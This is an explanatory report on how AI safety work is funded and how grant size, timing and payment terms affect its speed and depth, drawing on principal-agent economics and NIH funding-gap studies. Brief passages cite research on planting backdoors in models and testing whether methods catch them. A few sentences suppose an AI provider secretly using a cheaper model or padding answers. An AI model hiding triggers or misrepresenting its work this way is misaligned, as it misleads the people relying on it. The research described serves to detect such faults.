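# How funding and payment structures shape the pace and thoroughness of AI safety work

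## Who pays for AI safety work, and on what terms?

AI safety work is research, testing and engineering to find and reduce the harm AI systems might cause. Foundations, governments, AI companies, investors and customers pay for it. The amount, timing and conditions of their payments vary, and can affect how soon the work gets done and how careful it is. Researchers have measured such effects mostly in other fields, including biomedical research, auditing, credit rating and drug review, and very little in AI safety.

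### What counts as safety work

Safety research studies why AI systems misbehave and how to prevent it. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now named Coefficient Giving, listed 21 areas of technical research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). They range from finding inputs that make a model break its developer's rules to mathematical theory about why models behave well in some new situations and badly in others. Evaluation means testing what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Safeguards are the filters, access limits and training methods that block harmful behaviour. Monitoring means watching a system while people use it. One technique on Open Philanthropy's list is to catch harmful actions by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

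Developers, the companies that train AI models, do all of these things. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* states that the leading AI companies conduct most safety research on the largest models. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, says this is because some of the work depends on access to the most capable models, known as frontier models, and on computing power that outsiders rarely have. University groups and nonprofits do much of the rest. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. Government institutes run their own tests and fund other people's research. Deployers, the organisations that use systems built by others, may pay for their own checks.

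Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds academic research, argues that companies often have weaker commercial reasons to pay for basic safety science than for better products, because the benefits of the science are spread widely or arrive late. The foundation has a stake in this argument because it uses it to justify its own grants. But the reasoning is standard for public goods, and it explains why charity and government money matter for AI safety even though AI companies are so wealthy.

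### Pace and thoroughness

The pace of safety work could be measured as the time from application to funding, from funding to a first result, and from that result to a decision such as whether to release a model. Funders publish figures mainly for the wait before funding. The training organisation BlueDot Impact reports an average of five days for grants of up to $20,000, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes how the foundation approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. The foundation chose that case to show its speed, so its usual wait is probably longer.

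Thoroughness is how much of the relevant risk the work examines and how likely it is to find a fault that exists. Hours of testing and the number of risks covered are easy to count, but they measure effort. Schmidt Sciences also warns that many current tests are brittle, highly correlated and easy to train a model to pass, so a long list of them may cover little more than a short one. A more direct method is to plant a fault and see whether anyone finds it. Open Philanthropy asked for research of this kind, in which one team hides a "backdoor" (a trigger that switches on bad behaviour) in a model and then checks whether standard methods catch or remove it. Faults that surface only after release give another, later measure.

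### The main sources of money

Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, keeps a map of funders, last updated on 1 November 2026. It warns that many of its numbers are best guesses from public information. The table combines Manifund's figures with the funders' own.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn | Its own count of commitments; 2026 is a projection |
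| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | Manifund's estimate for 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 2025 from a staff member's post; 2026 from a target since removed from its website |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Its own figures; smaller 2026 rounds still to come |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | An estimate for 2025; private communications for 2026 |
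| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Its own figure for 2025; Manifund's estimate for 2026 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2m | $4m | Public grants database for 2025; an expectation for 2026 |

Coefficient Giving is the dominant funder of AI safety work. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other ways of bringing people into the field). Manifund, which counts a wider set of Coefficient's grants, puts their total at $409 million for 2025, about 72 per cent of the roughly $566 million given that year by all the funders on its map. The share is approximate because some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. The funders also share sources of money, as Moskovitz personally supplied $29 million of the Survival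 and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. This concentration matters most for the groups that test developers' models.

Coefficient's totals count commitments, which it may pay out over years. Its 2026 commitments include more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The totals also depend on what counts as safety work. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, published by the news outlet Transformer, put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million. That is a fourteenth of the foundation's own figure for its broader category, though the two figures could both be right. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.

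Smaller funders serve people whom large foundations rarely reach. According to its parent organisation, EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026. Many went to individuals and to projects with no track record. The fund closed in August 2026. In the closing statement, one departing manager said that grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects had created legal risk for the charity that housed the fund, so he had begun to limit which grants he would consider. LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000.

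The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 for Moskovitz too. SFF (2025) expected its 2025 round to distribute $34.92 million. Its main 2026 round came to $63 million, against its own forecast of $14 million to $28 million, so applicants could hardly have planned around the forecast. Schmidt Sciences spent $10 million on 27 research projects in 2025. It closed three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 and had promised decisions on two of them for the summer. By 1 November it had announced no winners for any of the three.

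Governments pay for AI safety work by employing staff and awarding grants. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the science ministry, employs more than 100 technical staff and runs several grant programmes. In the United States, the AI Forge programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offers university-led teams one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

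AI companies also fund safety work by outside organisations. In late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, joined several philanthropists to set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients that shared over $5 million, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They include Apollo Research and SecureBio, which both build tests and monitors for dangerous model behaviour. An independent body, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing and the Forum took over. The companies' association therefore now manages money for research on the risks of their products. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects, and Manifund concludes that the fund is winding down.

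A much larger source of company-linked funding is just starting. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to support independent testing of AI models, according to OpenAI. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, a programme that also covers biological and cyber threats. By November it had published no list of recipients and no way to apply. Some funders refuse such money. The Astralis Foundation, which hopes to direct about $100 million in 2026, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

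The main gap in the funding data is how much AI companies spend internally on safety. OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in safety research but gives no amount. If developers do most of the safety research on the largest models, as Schmidt Sciences states, then a total of outside grants omits a large part of the spending, perhaps most of it. Calculating a total for the whole field would also require a rule for how much of an engineer's time to count as safety work, since the same training method can make a model both safer and easier to sell.

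### Size, timing, conditions and choice

Payments for safety work differ in their size, their timing, their conditions and in who chooses the recipient.

The size of funding means both the amount and how long it lasts. BlueDot makes grants as small as $100, while in 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and describes this as its largest AI safety grant. A group's runway is the time it can keep operating on the money in its account, so a group that holds $600,000 and spends $50,000 a month has a runway of 12 months.

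Some funders pay in arrears, which means the recipient spends first and is paid afterwards. UK AISI's *Grants* page describes this arrangement for the institute's Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The institute pays monthly, after the researcher has reported on milestones (the agreed results or dates on which payment depends). It will consider a single advance payment only in exceptional circumstances. A university can cover three months of salaries while it waits, but a new nonprofit may run short of cash.

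Funders also split large sums into tranches, or instalments, and often release each one only when the recipient has met a condition. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes the $1 billion, which covers several causes besides AI, as an early tranche of a $25 billion commitment. A funder can change its mind about money it has promised but not yet paid. In October 2026, SFF withdrew the unpaid remainder of one recommended grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements, though an earlier, faster grant to the same person had already gone out.

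Conditions determine what the recipient may do with the money. An unrestricted grant, also called general support, pays for any part of an organisation's work, as with the $25.6 million that Coefficient gave BlueDot over three years. A project grant ties the money to one plan. Some funders also set conditions on results. The Foresight Institute, which funds AI projects of roughly $30,000 to $100,000, requires grantees to release all funded work as open source. It also caps overheads at 10 per cent.

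A payment can also depend on success. Push funding, such as an ordinary research grant, pays for work in advance, so the funder bears the loss if the work fails. Pull funding pays for a result once it exists, which shifts that loss to the researcher. SFF has announced a pull payment, a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which frontier AI companies check one another's security under independent supervision. The organiser has to find the money for the inspection first, although SFF will also consider grants for preparing one.

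The payer, its advisers or someone else may choose who receives the money. At Coefficient, a typical grant needs the approval of one person besides the employee who investigated it, a rule the foundation adopted to speed up decisions. For SFF's 2025 round, twelve recommenders in three groups advised Tallinn, and SFF (2025) named nine of them. Manifund lets individual "regrantors" decide how to give away their budgets. A company that pays for an evaluation of its own model chooses the evaluator.

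### An example: the Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Project is a fund that combines these features. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft and others then joined, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that they brought the total to £27 million.

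The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing resources. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000, more than twice the Challenge Fund's maximum per project.

Applicants waited more than five months, from the 10 September 2025 deadline in UK AISI's *How to apply* to the government's announcement of the awards on 20 February 2026. The timetable allowed only a week for the first sorting, but more than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. The institute assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team. It shortlisted 101, worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The institute therefore used much of the wait to scrutinise applications, and it helped shape the projects before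 paying for them.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the pool. It says the money does not influence the existing selection process and only lets the fund support more projects that had already passed review. The dates fit this account, since researchers had applied five months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution. But this assurance comes from the funder itself and concerns a round whose subject and applicants were settled before that announcement. It does not address how researchers might frame later proposals once they know that four large technology companies help pay for the grants.

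Researchers also can't always rely on a grant programme to continue. In its press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the British government promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026. UK AISI now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. A research group that had waited for the second round to apply would have lost most of a year.

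## What does economic theory predict when care is hard to observe?

A funder or developer that pays for a safety test receives a report but rarely sees how hard the evaluator looked. A report of "no dangerous behaviour found" reads much the same after a month of inventive testing as after a week of routine checks. Economists call this problem moral hazard. It arises when one party (the agent) does work that another (the principal) pays for and benefits from, but the principal can't observe the agent's effort. The agent then has a reason to take less care, because extra care takes time and mostly benefits the principal.

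*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the same problem in the sale of AI services. A customer who asks an AI service to summarise medical records can't see whether the provider used a strong, expensive model or a weak, cheap one. The payment terms affect which shortcut is tempting. A provider that charges per token (a small unit of text) gains from long-winded answers, while one that charges a flat subscription gains from answers that are worse but cheaper to produce.

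The usual remedy is to pay for results. This works well when one number can measure most of the job. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) cites research showing that windscreen installers at the American company Safelite became more productive after managers replaced fixed wages with piece rates. But results also depend on luck, so paying for them makes a worker's income risky. In the standard theory, the best bonus is therefore smaller when the measure of performance is noisier or the worker dislikes risk more. This doesn't explain why so many people earn a fixed salary in jobs with good measures of output.

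### Paying for reports can reduce the depth of testing

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is a bonus for teachers based on test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the model, such a bonus makes people work harder and shifts their effort towards the task that pays.

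An AI evaluator faces a similar choice. Suppose it puts effort e₁ into delivering reports and effort e₂ into depth of testing, such as trying unusual attacks and following up odd results. The developer counts reports and pays b per unit of e₁. It can't measure depth, but the evaluator cares about depth for its own sake, as if it earned 0.4 per unit of e₂. Effort costs the evaluator ½(e₁² + e₂²) + 0.5e₁e₂. The squared terms mean that each extra unit of work is harder than the one before. The last term means that work on one task makes the other more costly, for instance because the same tired staff do both. The evaluator therefore chooses e₁ and e₂ to maximise

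b·e₁ + 0.4e₂ − ½(e₁² + e₂²) − 0.5e₁e₂.

It adds effort to each task until one more unit costs exactly what it brings in, which gives two equations:

b = e₁ + 0.5e₂ (for reports)

0.4 = e₂ + 0.5e₁ (for depth)

The equation for depth rearranges to e₂ = 0.4 − 0.5e₁. Putting this into the equation for reports gives b = 0.75e₁ + 0.2, and so

e₁ = (b − 0.2)/0.75 and e₂ = (0.4 − 0.5b)/0.75.

| Pay per unit of reporting (b) | Effort on reports (e₁) | Effort on depth (e₂) | Total effort |
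|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

As b rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the evaluator's total effort doubles, but depth falls to zero. The evaluator hasn't cheated and is working harder than before, but only on the task that pays. A developer that looked only at hours worked and reports delivered would consider the higher rate a success.

The best rate depends on how much the developer values depth. With these costs, and if the developer can count reports without error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the best rate, b, at the value of a unit of reporting minus half the value of a unit of depth. If each is worth 1 to the developer, the best rate is 0.5. If depth is worth 1.5 and reporting is still worth 1, the best rate falls to 0.25, and the developer gets almost no reports.

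A fixed fee can be the best contract even when part of the work is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is home renovation, where owners could easily add a bonus for finishing on time but rarely do. In their model, if the job is worthless without careful workmanship and nobody can measure that care, a bonus for speed would draw all the builder's attention to speed. The owner therefore does best to pay a flat price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

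### When the prediction fails

Depth falls only if the two tasks compete. They might instead help each other, for example if the software that produces the reports also flags odd results to investigate. If the last term in the cost formula becomes −0.5e₁e₂ to reflect this, raising b from 0.2 to 0.8 increases depth from 0.67 to 1.07. Without that term, depth stays at 0.4 whatever the developer pays for reports. Anyone designing a payment scheme for evaluators therefore needs to know whether fast reporting and deep testing compete for the same hours.

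The example also assumes that the evaluator would do some careful work unpaid. An evaluator that did not care about depth would provide none however much it was paid per report, so a bonus for reports would not reduce depth. The example keeps the evaluator's concern for depth at 0.4 as its pay rises. Ederer and Manso review psychological research finding that performance pay can undermine creative work. If payment per report also weakened the evaluator's pride in its testing, depth would fall faster than in the table.

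The problem shrinks once the payer can measure depth. If the developer in the example paid 0.4 per unit of depth as well as 0.8 per unit of reporting, the evaluator would put 0.53 into each. Planted faults offer a rough measure of depth. A funder could, for example, base part of the payment on the share of planted backdoors that an evaluator finds.

Close inspection is expensive, but a payer can save money by inspecting only some of the work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a test of this idea by Saig and colleagues, in which an AI provider secretly chooses which of three models to use, and the customer wants the strongest. The customer sees the length of the answer for free and can pay to have the answer compared with one from a more advanced model. In the best contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it, but inspects short answers and pays $0.47 for each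 one that compares well. This contract left the customer 14 per cent better off than the best one based on length alone. The researchers calculated that gain from benchmark data and made no payments to a real provider, which might learn to pad its answers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies that don't require measuring thoroughness. One is to split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with steadier pay. A testing organisation could pay one team for each standard test it runs and put another on salary to search for unexpected failures. This helps only if the tasks can be separated. When one person writes both the tests and the report, speed can still come at the expense of care.

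The other remedy is to restrict competing activities. An employer who can't reward careful work can at least forbid side jobs that would take time from it. The model therefore predicts more rules and weaker bonuses in jobs where performance is hard to measure.

Evidence from ordinary businesses fits these predictions. Anderson and Schmittlein, whose work Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, studied why some electronics companies employ their own sales staff while others hire independent agents on commission. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was the difficulty of measuring what each salesperson sold. In fast food, franchise owners keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no bonus based on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that strong rewards for current sales do less harm in a franchise because the owner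 also loses money if the restaurant deteriorates. These patterns are correlations, and none of the businesses does safety work.

### Exploration needs patience and a later reward

In much safety research, unlike in the multitask model, nobody yet knows which method will succeed, and a researcher must choose between a familiar method and a new one. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this choice over two periods. The familiar method has a known chance of success. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but one success shows that it is probably better. A researcher who explores tries the new method, keeps it if it works and otherwise returns to the familiar one.

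To see how payment affects the choice, suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40 per cent chance of success at the first attempt and, if that succeeds, an 80 per cent chance at the next.

| | Chance of early success | Chance of late success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method in both periods | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| New method first | 40% | 62% | 1.02 |

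The 62 per cent combines a 40 per cent chance of continuing with the new method, which now succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a 60 per cent chance of returning to the familiar one, which succeeds half the time. Exploring is slightly better overall, even though the first attempt usually fails. A bonus for early success favours the familiar method, while a bonus for late success favours the new one. If the two bonuses are equal, the researcher is almost indifferent, so a little extra effort or risk would deter them from exploring.

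In Manso's model, the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for late success. Someone who fails early and succeeds later earns more than someone who succeeds early and fails later. A fixed wage alone isn't enough, because the researcher could do nothing and still be paid. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness, but it also pushes people towards methods they know will work.

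Manso also finds that exploration requires timely feedback and a long-term commitment from the payer. A promised reward for late success does little to motivate a researcher whose funder may leave after the first disappointing result. This is a reason not to judge an unproven AI safety idea by its results in the first few months.

Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory at Harvard Business School, and Manso and two other colleagues tested it on two funders of biomedical research. A laboratory makes it easier to isolate the effect of pay, because experimenters can assign otherwise similar people to different contracts. Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period they chose a location, price, colour and amounts of lemon and sugar, with more than six million possible combinations.

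In a letter, the previous manager recommended a fairly profitable recipe for the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The best location was the school district, but it needed a very different product, so participants who moved there and kept most of the old recipe earned less at first. After each period, participants saw their profit and one piece of customer feedback.

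The experimenters compared three forms of pay:

| Contract | Participants | Ended in the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage each period | 51 | 60% |
| Half of profits in all 20 periods | 46 | 40% |
| Half of profits in the last 10 periods only | 47 | 80% |

People who earned a share of profits from the start mostly adjusted the old recipe. In the first 10 periods they tried a different location half the time, compared with 80 per cent for those on the delayed contract. People on a fixed wage explored a lot, but less systematically. Only 55 per cent of them kept careful notes of their choices and profits, compared with 82 per cent under the delayed contract.

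The experimenters then gave other participants the delayed contract with a threat to end the experiment after 10 periods if their early profits were too low. The share who found the best location fell to 45 per cent. It recovered to 65 per cent when participants knew they would receive a payment if the experiment ended early. For a research group, the equivalent would be a guaranteed final payment if its funder stops a project.

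The results support the theory about how people respond to pay, but running a lemonade stand is far simpler than safety research. Sessions lasted about an hour, and participants earned $24 on average. They saw their exact profit after every period, so the experimenters could easily reward late success. A safety funder may not know even after five years whether a method has made models safer. The fixed wage resembles a grant with no later test of results. Participants who received it did better than those paid for immediate performance, but they did not do better than those offered the delayed reward.

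### Reviewing AI that is nearly always right

Care can be hard to reward even when the payer can check every answer. Suppose a reviewer corrects an AI system's judgements about whether messages are dangerous, and the AI is wrong once in a thousand cases. A careless reviewer who approves everything scores 99.9 per cent, only 0.1 percentage points below a perfect reviewer, so their pay would hardly differ if it were based on accuracy.

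*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses this problem, building on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. In its model, the AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e), at a personal cost of c(e). The final answer is therefore correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

Suppose the payer gives R for each correct answer. A little more effort increases the reviewer's expected pay by R·p·q′(e), where q′(e) is the extra chance of catching an error. It costs the reviewer c′(e). The reviewer stops where these are equal, so the payer must offer

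R = c′(e) / (p·q′(e)).

Halving the error rate p doubles the necessary payment R, because p is in the denominator. Yin and colleagues use q(e) = e and c(e) = ½e² in their simulations. With those formulas, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors bears a cost of 0.32 per answer, and R must equal 0.8/p.

| AI error rate | Payment per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 1% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 800 |

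Yin and colleagues prove that when reviewers are risk-neutral and their pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. This is the "incentive collapse". Random spot checks don't prevent it, because a careless reviewer usually passes them too.

For other payment rules based on accuracy, including those that compare reviewers with one another, the researchers prove that the payment must still grow without limit, but possibly much more slowly. For risk-neutral reviewers, the minimum payment grows with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

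The proof of this weaker result covers a single payment rule that must keep reviewers careful at every possible error rate. A payer who knows the error rate can pay less by judging many answers together. In the example with a 1 per cent error rate, the payer could offer one large bonus for a batch of 100 answers with no mistakes. A reviewer who approved everything would lose the bonus almost two times in three. The expected payment needed to sustain the same effort would be 0.8 per answer, compared with 80 under separate payments. But the payer would have to verify all 100 answers, and the batch would have to grow to about 1,000 if the error rate were 0.1 per cent.

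Yin and colleagues propose that the payer plant wrong AI answers in a small, random share of tasks, which they call sentinels, and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. The reviewer can't tell which tasks these are, so has a reason to check every task. In the same example, planting errors in 5 per cent of tasks and paying a bonus of 16 for each correction would lead the reviewer to catch 80 per cent of errors. The expected bonus is 0.64 per task, however accurate the AI becomes. The payer must also cover any basic fee and the cost of preparing the planted errors.

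The method depends on planted errors that look real. If reviewers can recognise the planted errors, they can concentrate on those tasks and approve the rest. Yin and colleagues suggest using the AI's past mistakes, because these have no artificial pattern. Payers can produce altered answers in larger numbers, but reviewers may learn to spot them.

Simulations on survey and protein data suggested that combining planted errors with a better choice of tasks could reach the same statistical precision for about 70 to 80 per cent less money. But the simulated reviewers followed the model's assumptions, so the savings don't show how real people would behave.

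The same reasoning applies to an evaluator who is paid for correctly judging whether a model is safe. If nearly all models are safe, the evaluator can approve every one with little effort and nearly always be right. A client could test for this by planting dangerous behaviours in a few models, but only the kinds it has already thought of.

When careful review is expensive, some organisations may do less of it. In *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative reports that rational managers may delay adopting better AI, use it without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look.

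### Reputation, repeated dealings and professional norms

A contract can reward only what the payer can verify, usually within a fixed period, but an evaluator can still lose business if its carelessness comes to light much later. Suppose an evaluator saves $20,000 by skipping difficult tests and would lose $200,000 in future profits if clients found out. Skipping the tests is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. Published reports that name the evaluator and describe its methods raise that chance, because others can trace a missed fault back to the tests.

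Repeated dealings also let a client reward care that it notices but couldn't define in a contract. A developer's engineers may notice an unusually thoughtful evaluation and hire the same team again. This prospect encourages care only if the team expects to be around for the next contract. An evaluator with three months of funding left has little future income to protect, so short-term funding can weaken the incentive to maintain a reputation as well as interrupt the work.

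Reputation can also reward short-term work or leniency. Manso cites research on how career concerns push managers towards short-term projects, and a survey in which most financial executives said they would give up a worthwhile project to meet the current quarter's earnings forecast. Researchers whose next grant depends on a visible record of papers may likewise avoid slow or uncertain work. An evaluator whose clients prefer reassuring results might profit from a reputation for leniency.

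Professional norms instead change how much people care about depth when nobody is checking. In the evaluator example, suppose training and the respect of colleagues raise the value the evaluator places on depth from 0.4 to 0.6. At a rate of 0.5 per unit of reporting, effort on depth rises from 0.2 to 0.47, and effort on reports falls from 0.4 to 0.27. The developer gets more thorough work without having to measure it, but waits longer for its reports.

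The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that norms alone can't sustain attention when AI seldom fails. It bases this warning on an economic model, and an organisation could test it by planting errors in work checked by salaried reviewers who earn no bonus for finding them.

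## How does the timing of money affect the work?

Suppose a nonprofit wins £200,000 for a project that costs £20,000 a month for ten months. If the funder pays only on completion, the nonprofit has to advance the full £200,000. If the funder pays monthly, one month in arrears, the nonprofit has to advance at most £40,000, because it covers two months of costs before the first payment arrives. Each further month of delay adds £20,000 to that amount.

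| When the funder pays | Most the nonprofit must advance |
|---|---|
| Before the work | £0 |
| Monthly, one month in arrears | £40,000 |
| Monthly, two months in arrears | £60,000 |
| On completion | £200,000 |

A small organisation might have to turn down a grant that pays only on completion. Suppose it has £150,000 in the bank, no other income and costs of £10,000 a month, and the project would add £20,000 a month. It would run out of money after five months, with the project half finished. If the grant instead paid £20,000 a month, one month in arrears, the organisation could finish the project and its balance would never fall below £10,000. But if one payment near the end arrived a month late, it would be overdrawn.

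UK AISI's Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and at first paid on completion. Three months later, in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, UK AISI announced that it would pay monthly in arrears instead. By then it had received more than a hundred applications and comments from potential applicants. It said the change would ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations. The announcement came too early to show whether more small organisations then applied. Advance payments are rare, and UK AISI decides on them case by case according to need, so an organisation can't count on one when deciding whether to apply.

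The fund's timetable adds to the wait. UK AISI aims to sort first applications within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then typically spend two weeks on a full application, and the institute decides within another four, which makes up to ten weeks in total. A kick-off meeting follows within two weeks of both sides signing the grant agreement. If the first payment arrives two months after work begins, a researcher could wait almost five months from application to payment, even if the agreement takes no time to negotiate. These times are targets, and applicants to the institute's larger Alignment Project waited over five months just for the announcement.

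### What funding gaps do to laboratories

The best measurements of late funding come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US biomedical research. Its largest type of research grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years and is meant to be enough to establish an independent laboratory. The laboratory must then apply for renewal. Late federal budgets and slow reviews can leave a gap in funding between the original grant and its renewal.

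Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, used spending records from 31 universities to compare laboratories whose renewal began more than 30 days late with laboratories whose renewal began on time. All of them got their renewals in the end, so the comparison separates the effect of delay from that of rejection. A little over a fifth of the renewals were late. The effects depended heavily on whether the laboratory had other large grants:

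| | Laboratories with one R01 | Laboratories with several |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals studied | 356, of which 72 late | 693, of which 165 late |
| Effect of a late renewal on spending | 52% lower over 16 months; 96% lower in the worst month | Roughly stable |
| Effect on the number of people paid from NIH grants, one month after expiry | 87% fewer | 22% fewer |

The median laboratory with one R01 spent $17,100 a month, $13,900 of it on staff, so it could save little by postponing purchases. When renewal was late, spending took about nine months after the old grant expired to catch up with that of laboratories renewed on time. A year after expiry, postgraduate researchers from laboratories with one late R01 were still 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant's payroll.

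The figures partly overstate the cuts. NIH lets laboratories spend money up to 90 days before a new grant starts, so laboratories that knew their renewal was coming could spend more just as the others became cautious. Tham also couldn't see money that universities provided from their own funds, which may have kept some staff employed. A university administrator said it was generally easier to get such money for expenses such as live animals than for salaries. NIH also doesn't delay grants at random, and it may renew the projects it rates highest first.

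Tham found no measurable effect on publications or citations in a much larger sample of more than 22,000 renewals, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether delays reduce research output. Scientists might use a funding gap to write papers or plan experiments, and papers appear so long after the work that the effect of a few lost months is hard to detect. The study is good evidence that late funding interrupts paid work, but it does not show how much research is lost.

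Funders have some control over the delays. During the government shutdowns of fiscal year 1996, more than 40 per cent of grant renewals were late at the National Cancer Institute, compared with just over 10 per cent at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, though both are part of NIH and faced the same shutdowns. The allergy institute says it is diligent about making awards from the temporary budgets Congress passes when the full budget is late, which may explain some of the difference.

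### The people who leave

A laboratory may lose staff during a funding delay and not get them back when the money arrives. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham and colleagues linked about 17,700 people in NIH-funded laboratories to US tax and census records and followed them for five years after a grant expired. In laboratories with one R01, a late renewal raised by 3 percentage points the chance that a person had no job in the United States. In laboratories renewed on time, the share without a US job rose from 4.2 to 12.3 per cent over the same period, so a delay added more than a third to the usual rise.

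Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers saw the largest increase, at 6 points. Faculty were barely affected, probably because many have permanent contracts. In laboratories with several R01s, there was again no clear effect on any group.

About half of the people pushed out of US jobs had left the country by the 2020 census. Some presumably took research posts elsewhere, but 2.6 points of the 3-point rise came from people who weren't publishing either. Delays also made some people leave sooner who would have left anyway. University employment fell by 5 points at first, but the gap closed after two years as people from the other laboratories left too.

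Among people who kept working in the United States, those from laboratories with a late renewal earned 15 per cent less after one year and 38 per cent less after five. These estimates are less certain because a delay may affect who stays in the country.

Funding gaps longer than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Tham and colleagues take this as a sign that universities can't bridge even a short gap. Their interviews with six laboratory heads suggest another reason, that people leave because they don't know whether the money will come. One technician had already taken a new job when the laboratory's grant arrived. Another laboratory head described a union contract that required six months' notice to staff whose funding was not secure. A funder that decides whether to renew a grant six months before it ends could therefore prevent some of the harm without spending more.

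Like the laboratories with one R01, many AI safety nonprofits depend on a single funder, and they usually have no university to move staff onto another payroll. Some also have much shorter grants, so they risk a funding gap more often. But a computer-based project may be easier to restart than one with live animals. A safety researcher who leaves a nonprofit might also do similar work at an AI company, in which case the field loses less than the nonprofit does. Nobody appears to have measured these effects in AI safety, and the NIH percentages are a poor guide to their size.

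### When a funder disappears

In November 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a major source of AI safety grants, collapsed in a few days. It was a philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. According to *Future Fund*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a charity discussion site, the fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion by the end of the year. It made about $100 million of grants. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quoted the open letter in which they said the fund would be unable to honour "many committed grants".

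Some recipients who had already been paid were also in trouble, because their grants might have contained money that belonged to FTX's customers. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from those customers, and a jury later convicted him. The American Bankruptcy Institute, summarising a Reuters report, described researchers at top universities who never got what the fund had promised and others who were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

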